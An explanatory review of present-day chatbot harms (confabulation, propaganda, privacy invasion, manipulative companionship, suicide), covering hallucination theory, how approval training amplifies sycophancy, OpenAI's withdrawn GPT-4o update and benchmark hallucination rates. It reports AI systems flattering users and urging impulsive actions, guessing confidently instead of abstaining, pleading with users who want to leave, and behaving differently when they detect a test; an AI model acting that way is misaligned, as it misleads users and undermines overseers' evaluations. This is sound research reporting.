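# Confabulation, Propaganda, Privacy Invasion, Manipulative Companionship and Suicide: The Evidence on Present-Day Harms of AI Systems

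## The five harms and the kinds of evidence

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. They run on language models, which developers train to predict text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for the governments behind a series of AI summits, estimates that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems each week. Researchers, journalists and courts have documented five kinds of harm to those users and to people around them: confabulation, propaganda, privacy invasion, manipulative companionship and suicide.

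Confabulation is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a model summarising a patient's notes might add a diagnosis that no doctor made. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives much the same example, and also counts invented citations and replies that contradict the user's own text. Most people call this "hallucination". Some who commented on the guide disliked that word because it attributes a human mind to software. "Confabulation", a psychiatric term for false memories, has the same problem.

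Propaganda is material that someone produces to move public opinion for their own ends, usually while hiding who wrote it. One operator can have a model write a thousand comments, each in the voice of a different invented voter. A coordinated campaign of this sort is called an influence operation. NIST prefers the narrower term disinformation, which means false or misleading content from someone who intends to deceive, and uses misinformation for falsehoods that people spread without that intent. Propaganda can also be entirely true, so fact-checking will not always expose it. The vocabulary has also become political. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023).

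A model can invade privacy by repeating personal information from its training data or by inferring it. It may reproduce a stranger's phone number because it stored the page containing the number during training, which researchers call memorisation. In attribute inference, the model works out facts a user never stated, such as their city and age from complaints about a tram line and a school exam. NIST points out that a wrong inference can also do harm, for instance when someone bases a decision about a person on it.

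Manipulative companionship means cultivating a user's attachment in ways that serve the product at the user's expense. For example, a user types that she is going to bed, and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her. The nearest term in NIST's 2024 guide is "emotional entanglement", which the guide covers in little more than a sentence.

The last harm is a suicide, or an attempt, in which conversations with a chatbot may have played a part. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) mentions seven more lawsuits that November with similar allegations. The other four harms consist of something a system produces or an operator does, but a suicide is an event in a person's life with many possible causes, so connecting it to a chatbot takes different evidence.

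### How developers make a chatbot

Developers begin with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. They run a huge amount of text through it, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After "The capital of France is", an untrained network spreads its probabilities almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make "Paris" slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and styles of argument, because all of these help it predict text. Nothing in the procedure labels a sentence as true, so NIST treats confabulation as a natural result of the design. Theorists have since worked out the mathematics behind it.

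After this stage, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. It learns to do that in post-training, when developers gather several answers to the same request, have people or another model rate them, and adjust the weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more probable. Polite manners, refusals and the habit of suggesting a crisis line come largely from post-training. Much of the flattery probably does too, because people tend to rate agreement highly. This tendency to flatter and agree is usually called sycophancy. OpenAI once released an update of its GPT-4o model that was meant to be more personable. Carlini recalls that users could get it to agree with just about anything, and the company withdrew it after a weekend.

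A companion app can run on the same kind of model as a general chatbot, but the company sells it as a friend, partner or character. The company gives the companion a name and a history, has it remember the user's life, and often lets it claim feelings. Bengio and colleagues report that such apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people. In practice the two kinds of product overlap, because people confide in general chatbots too. The 16-year-old in the lawsuit, for example, was using ChatGPT.

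### Where the harm comes from

Each of the five harms can arise because the model makes a mistake, because someone misuses it, or because the product rewards behavior that harms the user. The table gives an example of each combination of harm and cause.

| Harm | The model errs | Someone misuses it | The product rewards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | It produces a court case that never existed | A marketer fills websites with unchecked text | Raters prefer a confident guess to "I don't know" |
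| Propaganda | It repeats a false story from the web | An operator orders posts for fake accounts | It flatters whatever politics the user brings |
| Privacy invasion | It recites a memorised phone number | A stalker uses it to locate a photograph | A company keeps intimate chats for their commercial value |
| Manipulative companionship | It slips into a romantic role that nobody requested | A fraudster uses it to play a lover | It pleads with a user who wants to leave |
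| Suicide | It misses a plain sign of danger | A user talks it out of its safeguards | It agrees with a despairing user's reasoning |

Confabulation comes mainly from error, propaganda mainly from misuse, and manipulative companionship mainly from product incentives. All three contribute to privacy invasion and suicide. Official schemes classify these harms differently, and they disagree about companionship in particular. A footnote in NIST's guide sorts risks into malfunction, misuse and effects on society at large. It lists privacy under all three and emotional entanglement under misuse. Bengio and colleagues place companion apps among "systemic" risks, which follow from widespread use. Neither category quite fits an app whose maker earns more the longer a lonely person uses it. Carlini, who works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, comes closer with separate categories for accidents, sycophancy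 and misuse.

Carlini borrows a distinction from the book *AI Snake Oil*, between technology that does harm because it fails and technology that does harm because it works. This difference affects how each harm changes as models improve. A more capable model should confabulate less, but it will also write better propaganda, infer more about people from less text and be a more absorbing companion.

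### Present harms and future catastrophe

Since 2023 researchers have argued over whether these harms should take priority over the possibility that future AI will escape human control. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them. In May several leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped collect the signatures, denied in *AI Poses Doomsday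 Risks* that the statement was a distraction. They argued that both present harms and extinction risk arise because developers cannot make systems behave exactly as intended and because competition rewards early release. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three studies. They randomly assigned 10,800 people to read headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, or to read nothing. In two of the studies the catastrophe headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. The second study found weak evidence that people thought those harms would be less serious, but the third did not reproduce it. These results are evidence against the idea that talk of doom distracts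 the public, but they measure readers' opinions minutes after a headline, not regulators' priorities or research budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on institutions as an open question. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a decade of talk about doom has mostly made the AI companies richer. Carlini compares the two camps to people protesting outside the same coal plant, some about soot and others about the climate, and would rather recruit for both from the researchers who are making models more capable.

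### What each kind of evidence can show

Every claim that a chatbot harmed someone depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the chatbot, a point NIST makes in a footnote about "baselines". Much of the difficulty in this field comes from making that comparison. Researchers have used seven kinds of evidence, which help answer five questions: whether the harm can happen, whether the system changes people, whether the harm has happened, how often it has happened, and whether the chatbot caused a particular outcome.

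Three kinds of evidence bear on whether the harm can happen. The first is theoretical work, in which researchers start from a description of how training works and derive what must follow, for example that a model trained in a certain way will make certain kinds of errors. Their conclusions apply to real products only as far as the description fits them. The second is tests of models alone, in which researchers put a fixed set of questions to a model and count its wrong answers and its abstentions, the times it declines to answer. This gives a rate, but only for those questions. Bengio and colleagues write of an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in use. They add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, so good conduct in a test may not carry over.

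Scripted conversations are closer to ordinary use. A researcher plays a user in crisis, sends the same lines to several chatbots, and has clinicians grade the replies. The method is attractive because it puts no real person at risk, but for the same reason it cannot show how a reply would have affected someone. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 10,000, a team that runs 300 scripted conversations has about a 97% chance of seeing none. At the same rate, a million such conversations among the public in a month would include around a hundred dangerous replies.

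Randomised experiments can test whether a system changes people. In a hypothetical trial, researchers toss a coin for each of 2,000 volunteers to decide who gets a companion app. Because only chance decides this, the two groups should start out alike in age, temperament and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. After a month, the researchers score everyone's loneliness from 0 to 100. The app group averages 46 and the other group 42. With groups of this size and an ordinary spread of scores, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 2 points, so the app very likely caused some of the difference.

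To judge whether 4 points is a lot, researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. A small average effect can still matter at the extremes. If scores follow a bell curve and the app raises everyone's score by 4 points, the number of people scoring above 82 rises from about 23 in every thousand to about 36. Some volunteers will never open the app, but researchers normally count them in the app group anyway, because dropping them would undo the random assignment. The result is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered the app, which tends to understate the app's effect on those who use it. Trials are more limited for suicide, the gravest harm, because it would be unethical to assign suicidal people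 to a chatbot that might endanger them, and deaths are too rare for a trial of 2,000 people to detect a change.

Records of deployed systems are the evidence that a harm has happened. They include court rulings on invented citations, companies' reports on accounts they have banned, and regulators' decisions. NIST cites a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread online in 2023 and briefly pushed down the stock market. One such case is enough to establish that a harm can happen outside a laboratory. But a collection of cases doesn't give a rate, which also requires the total number of people, answers or conversations among which the cases arose. A thousand court filings with invented citations would be a widespread problem if there were ten thousand filings in total, but a rare one if there were a hundred million. Records also favour cases that were easier to catch, so the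 recorded influence operations may be the clumsier ones.

Researchers estimate how often a harm occurs from surveys and from usage logs, which are the conversations that companies store. Logs include the total number of conversations, so a rate can be calculated, but the company holds them and chooses what to count as, say, a sign of distress. Survey results depend on who replies and what they remember. Both sources mostly yield correlations, meaning that two things tend to occur together. If a survey found that users of the imaginary app were 10 points lonelier than other people, the app might have made them lonely, lonely people might have sought out the app, or a bereavement might have led to both. A survey can't rule out the second and third explanations because it doesn't assign people to the app by coin toss.

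Clinical reports and court records concern whether a chatbot caused what happened to one person. A psychiatrist may describe a patient's illness alongside the patient's chats, or a family's lawyers may file the transcripts with a complaint. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, which no court may ever test if the parties settle. Counting cases does not establish cause. If 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 1,000 of an app's 10 million users would die by suicide in a year even if the app had no effect on anyone. The transcripts can supply details that averages leave out, such as what the person wrote, how the system replied, whether the replies urged the person towards help or away from it, and what happened in the hours that followed.

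## Why training produces confident errors and flattery

NIST treats confabulation as a natural result of predicting text, but that doesn't explain which facts a model is likely to get wrong, or how often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a mathematical answer in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. As an opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

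They argue that predicting text makes errors on certain facts unavoidable in the first stage of training, even if the training data contain no errors. They also argue that later training does not remove these errors because developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

### From judging statements to writing them

The proof compares writing a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Statisticians have studied such judgements for decades and know when they go wrong. Kalai and colleagues show how to use any language model to make these judgements, and prove that a model that judges badly must also write errors.

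Take all the plausible statements of some kind, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 1 April", and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Make up a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training data and half are errors picked at random. To judge an item, look up the probability that the model gives it, and call it valid if this is higher than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

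error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that a statement the model writes is false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of test items it puts on the wrong side of the line. The ratio |V|/|E| is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of training text above the line and the share of the model's output above it. A model with a small δ is calibrated in roughly the sense that a weather forecaster is if she predicts rain about as often as it rains.

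The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model writes falsehoods. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model must write that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The test included it with a probability of only half that, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. If the judge rejects true statements, it does so because the model gives each of them a probability below this threshold. Those statements make up some share of the training text, and about the same share of a calibrated model's output also falls below the threshold. The true statements in that range are too few, and each too improbable, to account for that much output, so most of it must be false.

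The argument depends on δ being small, which pretraining tends to ensure. If a model put too much or too little probability above the line, simply rescaling that probability would improve its predictions of the training text. An algorithm that adjusts the weights to improve those predictions should therefore make δ small.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to judge spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help it predict the next person's. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If the training data state birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are the only mention of a person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%, and a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays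 wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already proved a bound of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The newer theorem extends it to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

Counting the facts that appear only once in the training data gives an estimate of how much the data has missed, using a method due to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net belong to species caught only once, then about one in five of the next catches will be a species not yet in the net. In the same way, if a fifth of the birthday statements appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up next will be missing from the training data. A model that guesses a birthday for one of those people will be right about once in 365 times.

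The theorem's exact bound is the singleton rate minus corrections that depend on the number of possible wrong answers and the number of training examples, N. For birthdays, the corrections are 2/364, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and δ. With a billion examples, the first two total about one percentage point. With a million, they total about 12, which would cut a 20% bound by more than half. The researchers also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

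The theory fits the observation that models rarely get national capitals or Einstein's birthday wrong, since these facts appear repeatedly in the training data. It fits invented references less well. Most publications are mentioned many times, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this instead to models representing the information poorly. In their clearest example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes chunks such as "EEP" rather than individual letters. A related model that spelled the word out step by step counted correctly. Poor representation may well explain the invented references too, but then the singleton rate does not predict one of the best-known kinds of confabulation.

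### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors and that there is only one way to write each fact. Dropping either assumption should raise the error rate, so the bound is conservative. The theorem also assumes that the questions people ask resemble those in the training data, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They expect higher error rates when the questions differ, but they do not prove this.

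Calibration is the most important assumption, because the bound need not hold for a model that isn't calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes an error, but it is badly calibrated because its output looks nothing like ordinary text. They therefore limit the popular claim that hallucination is inevitable to base models, which have only been through pretraining. Post-training can make a model less calibrated, and OpenAI's own measurements show that this happened with GPT-4. The theorem therefore explains where the errors come from, but not why they persist in finished products.

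### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, another model marks each reply out of ten, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a helpful reply with factual errors.

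Ranking by accuracy alone puts OpenAI's o4-mini above its GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Of these, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest.

The researchers propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Each question sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, which is 3 points when t = 0.75. At that threshold, a model that is 60% sure of its answer should abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Under ordinary grading the expected score would be +0.6, so the model should guess. A model that is 80% sure should answer even with the penalty, because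 its expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2. If a model has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − (1−p)t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

The SAT, an American college entrance exam, used to penalize wrong answers. The researchers would also tell the model about the penalty in advance, which they call an open rubric. They would do this in the benchmarks that developers already care about, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore if every other score rewards guessing.

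For the *Nature* version, the researchers tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They had each model answer a question twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. With ordinary questions, this cut Grok 4's wrong answers from about 47% to 15%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the method. When the questions stated a penalty for wrong answers, the method raised all four models' scores. Scores also rose when the questions stated that there was no penalty, but in that case the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

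In the same experiment, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the penalty for a mistake is therefore of limited use if its confidence is too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports similar overconfidence when models rated their confidence in each of four mutually exclusive options. The totals should have been 100%, but they ran from roughly 135% to 243% when a user had supposedly proposed the answer, and from 198% to 315% when the model had.

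Customers may not want a more hesitant chatbot. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier research that traced overconfidence partly to preference training, because people prefer answers that sound certain. If so, changing the benchmarks would remove only one of the rewards for guessing. A company could adopt every open rubric and still train its model out of hesitating by asking users which answer they liked. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

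### How training on approval produces flattery

Training can make a chatbot overconfident if raters favour certainty, and sycophantic if they favour agreement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, people choose between pairs of replies, and developers use those choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score new replies. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, while keeping it fairly close to the model they started from.

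Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. In the usual reward model, the difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first to the second. In an idealised version of the next step, training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

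In a hypothetical example, a user writes that he thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. The starting model agrees with him 20% of the time and corrects him 80% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, and the model now agrees 27% of the time. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times, and the model agrees about 66% of the time, so a mild preference among raters has become the model's usual behaviour. If raters had instead chosen the correction in 60% of comparisons, training with β = 5 would have cut agreement to about 3%.

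The result also depends on how often the model agreed at first. With β = 5, a model that initially agreed with this user only 1% of the time would end up agreeing about 7% of the time. Flattery can therefore increase most, in percentage points, where the model already sometimes agreed with the user and sometimes corrected them.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, even when they know the reply is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that if shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, the problem should be worst when users rate replies to their own messages. This deserves a test, because a chatbot's thumbs-up button collects ratings of this kind.

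They did test other parts of the theory. They took a set of questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, and correction scored higher for the rest. When they generated several replies to a question and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The agreeing and correcting replies were written on instruction, and the reward models behind commercial chatbots may behave differently.

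The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a reply endorses a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They have not tried this in training, and it would require a reliable way to detect when a reply endorses a belief, which is hard when it does so only through what it leaves out. Better quality control of raters may not help much either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias. Companies often check raters by seeing whether they agree with one another, which does not reveal a bias they all share.

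### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of approval training going wrong is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

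The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that in some cases the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

The company's checks did not stop the release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. Because that response measured approval, it was a poor way to detect a model that had learned to win approval too well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Willison (2025), a programmer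 and blogger, quotes its admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The episode matches the theory closely, but it is not a clean test of it. OpenAI changed several things at once, calls its explanation an "early assessment", and has not published an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up reward.

### From theory to harm in use

None of this work shows how many errors people encounter. Applying the singleton bound to a real product would require knowing how often each fact appears in its training data, which companies rarely disclose, and then allowing for post-training and web search. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models but still does so, and only measurement can show how often. The theory of sycophancy likewise predicts which way training will push a model, but not how far, because that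 depends on raters and settings that companies keep private.

The mathematics also gives every error the same weight, whether it is a wrong birthday or a wrong drug dose. Agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia counts as much as agreeing with someone that his family is plotting against him. Kalai and colleagues make the same point by comparing an invented acronym with a false capacity limit for a lift. The harm an error does depends on who reads it, whether they check it and what they do next, none of which the equations include.

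## Benchmark tests of how often models confabulate

Researchers count confabulations in three main ways. In a closed-book test, a model answers factual questions without documents or web search, and graders compare its answers with a key. On SimpleQA, a test of this kind, o4-mini got about three-quarters of the questions wrong. In a summary test, the model summarises a document, and graders look for claims that the document doesn't support. In the third kind of test, a company samples the answers its product gave to real users and has people, or another model with web access, check the facts in them.

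All three produce a percentage called a hallucination rate, but the percentages are not comparable. Closed-book tests tend to use hard questions, because easy ones no longer separate the leading models. A summary test gives the model the facts, so its rate is usually much lower. It also defines errors differently, counting a true statement as an error if the document doesn't contain it and accepting a false one if the document does. The rate in real traffic depends on what people asked and on whether the company counts false claims or answers that contain them. For example, if 1% of claims are false and each answer makes 20 independent claims, about 18% of answers contain at least one falsehood.

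Changing the test can reverse the order of two models. *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a comparison by the software vendor CodingFleet, reports rates of 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on a summary test from the search company Vectara. Opus 4.7 did better on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test run by the company Artificial Analysis, whose figures imply a hallucination rate of about 86% for GPT-5.5.

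### What AA-Omniscience measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous ones and tried the rest on leading models to make sure they were hard. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A grading model marks "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect and an admission of ignorance as no attempt.

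The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of questions the model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it, so answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% sure. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in November 2025.

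The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partially correct answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it does not answer correctly. Multiplying this rate by the percentage of questions not answered correctly gives the percentage of all questions answered wrongly. A model with 68.4% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate answers about 22% of all questions wrongly (0.70 × 31.6), while one with 45% accuracy and a 4.3% rate answers about 2.4% wrongly.

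The rate can rise even when a model hasn't become less truthful. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right and 25% wrong, and abstains on 25%. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to most of the questions it used to abstain on, it might get 70% right and 25% wrong, and abstain on 5%. It makes as many errors as before, but its hallucination rate is now 83%.

A model can also have a low confabulation rate even if it answers few questions correctly. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, by contrast, ranked first for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding wrong answers when it could not give the right one.

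### What has improved since 2025

Artificial Analysis publishes each model's accuracy, net score and hallucination rate. Any two of these are enough to calculate the third, as well as the share of all questions the model got wrong. The table shows these calculations for six models. Because the published figures are rounded, the calculated hallucination rates could be off by several points.

| Model | Date of figures | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
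|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | about April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about April 2026 | 55% | 22% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | late 2026, version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

The best net score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 67 a year later. The real gain is probably larger, because the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gain, since average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the questions Artificial Analysis publishes and those it keeps private.

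Web search cannot explain the improvement either, since the models had no access to it. Most of the gain in Anthropic's models came from greater knowledge. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.2, the share of right answers more than doubled and the share of wrong ones fell by more than half, but the hallucination rate did not fall. When Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

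Google's models improved more by abstaining. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy at 55%, about the same as the 56% of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro was not in the top three on net score around April, so it scored no more than 20 and must have been wrong on at least 36% of questions, compared with 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have since lowered the hallucination rate to 4%, so each is wrong on at most 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy. These figures suggest that Google trained its models to abstain, but something else in training could have had the same effect.

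Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, but a user who especially needs to avoid mistakes might prefer Gemini 4 Carbon. If the test deducted nine points for each wrong answer instead of one, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, while a model that never answered would score zero. Carbon would score above zero as long as it got more than about 27% of questions right. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if the instructions stated the higher penalty, though the four models that Kalai's team tested with penalties of this size still answered too often.

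OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is not in the top three for net score, accuracy or hallucination rate. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, led the older version of the test with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests from Fable 5 to another model, which affects the Fable scores. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in the company's overall index, and that the published scores combine the two models' answers. Combined scores are reasonable for someone choosing a product, but they are a less exact guide to a single model's knowledge.

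Anthropic's own reports show that its models have not steadily improved at declining to answer when unsure. Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But in July 2026 it reported a "surprising number" of cases of Claude Opus 5 confidently giving an answer it was unsure of. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. The newer model gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

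Artificial Analysis has partly made the change to the main leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues proposed. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of its overall index, and avoiding hallucination another 5%.

### Search, other languages and easy questions

Most chatbots can now search the web, which should help with obscure facts like the heating value of coke. Jackson and colleagues argue that what a model remembers still matters, because it must understand a question, including any acronyms, before it can search well. Search also gives the model new text to misread, so its errors may resemble those in summary tests more closely. To measure the net effect, researchers would need to give the same model the same questions with and without search, but AA-Omniscience tests models only without it.

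AA-Omniscience is also a poor guide to how models answer questions in other languages. ECLeKTic tests models in twelve languages, using questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest error rate of the models compared, at 12.1%.

Hard questions also don't show how a model handles easy ones. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how many easy questions a model gets right on every attempt. This standard is stricter than ordinary accuracy, because a model with a 99% chance of being right on each attempt would get the same question right ten times in a row only about 90% of the time. The best model, from another company, scored 92.4%.

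### Whether test scores carry over to users

The questions people ask chatbots are rarely as neat as those in a benchmark. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home. Most people in this last group, the controls, used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, most often the National Health Service's.

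When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the controls at choosing what to do, and the controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

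In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Even when a model did mention a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were right, and the conditions users chose for their final answers were right only slightly more often.

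Some of the failures came from the models themselves. For example, two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions from MedQA about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer. The researchers also replaced the participants with a model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results in each scenario did not predict which conditions real people would miss.

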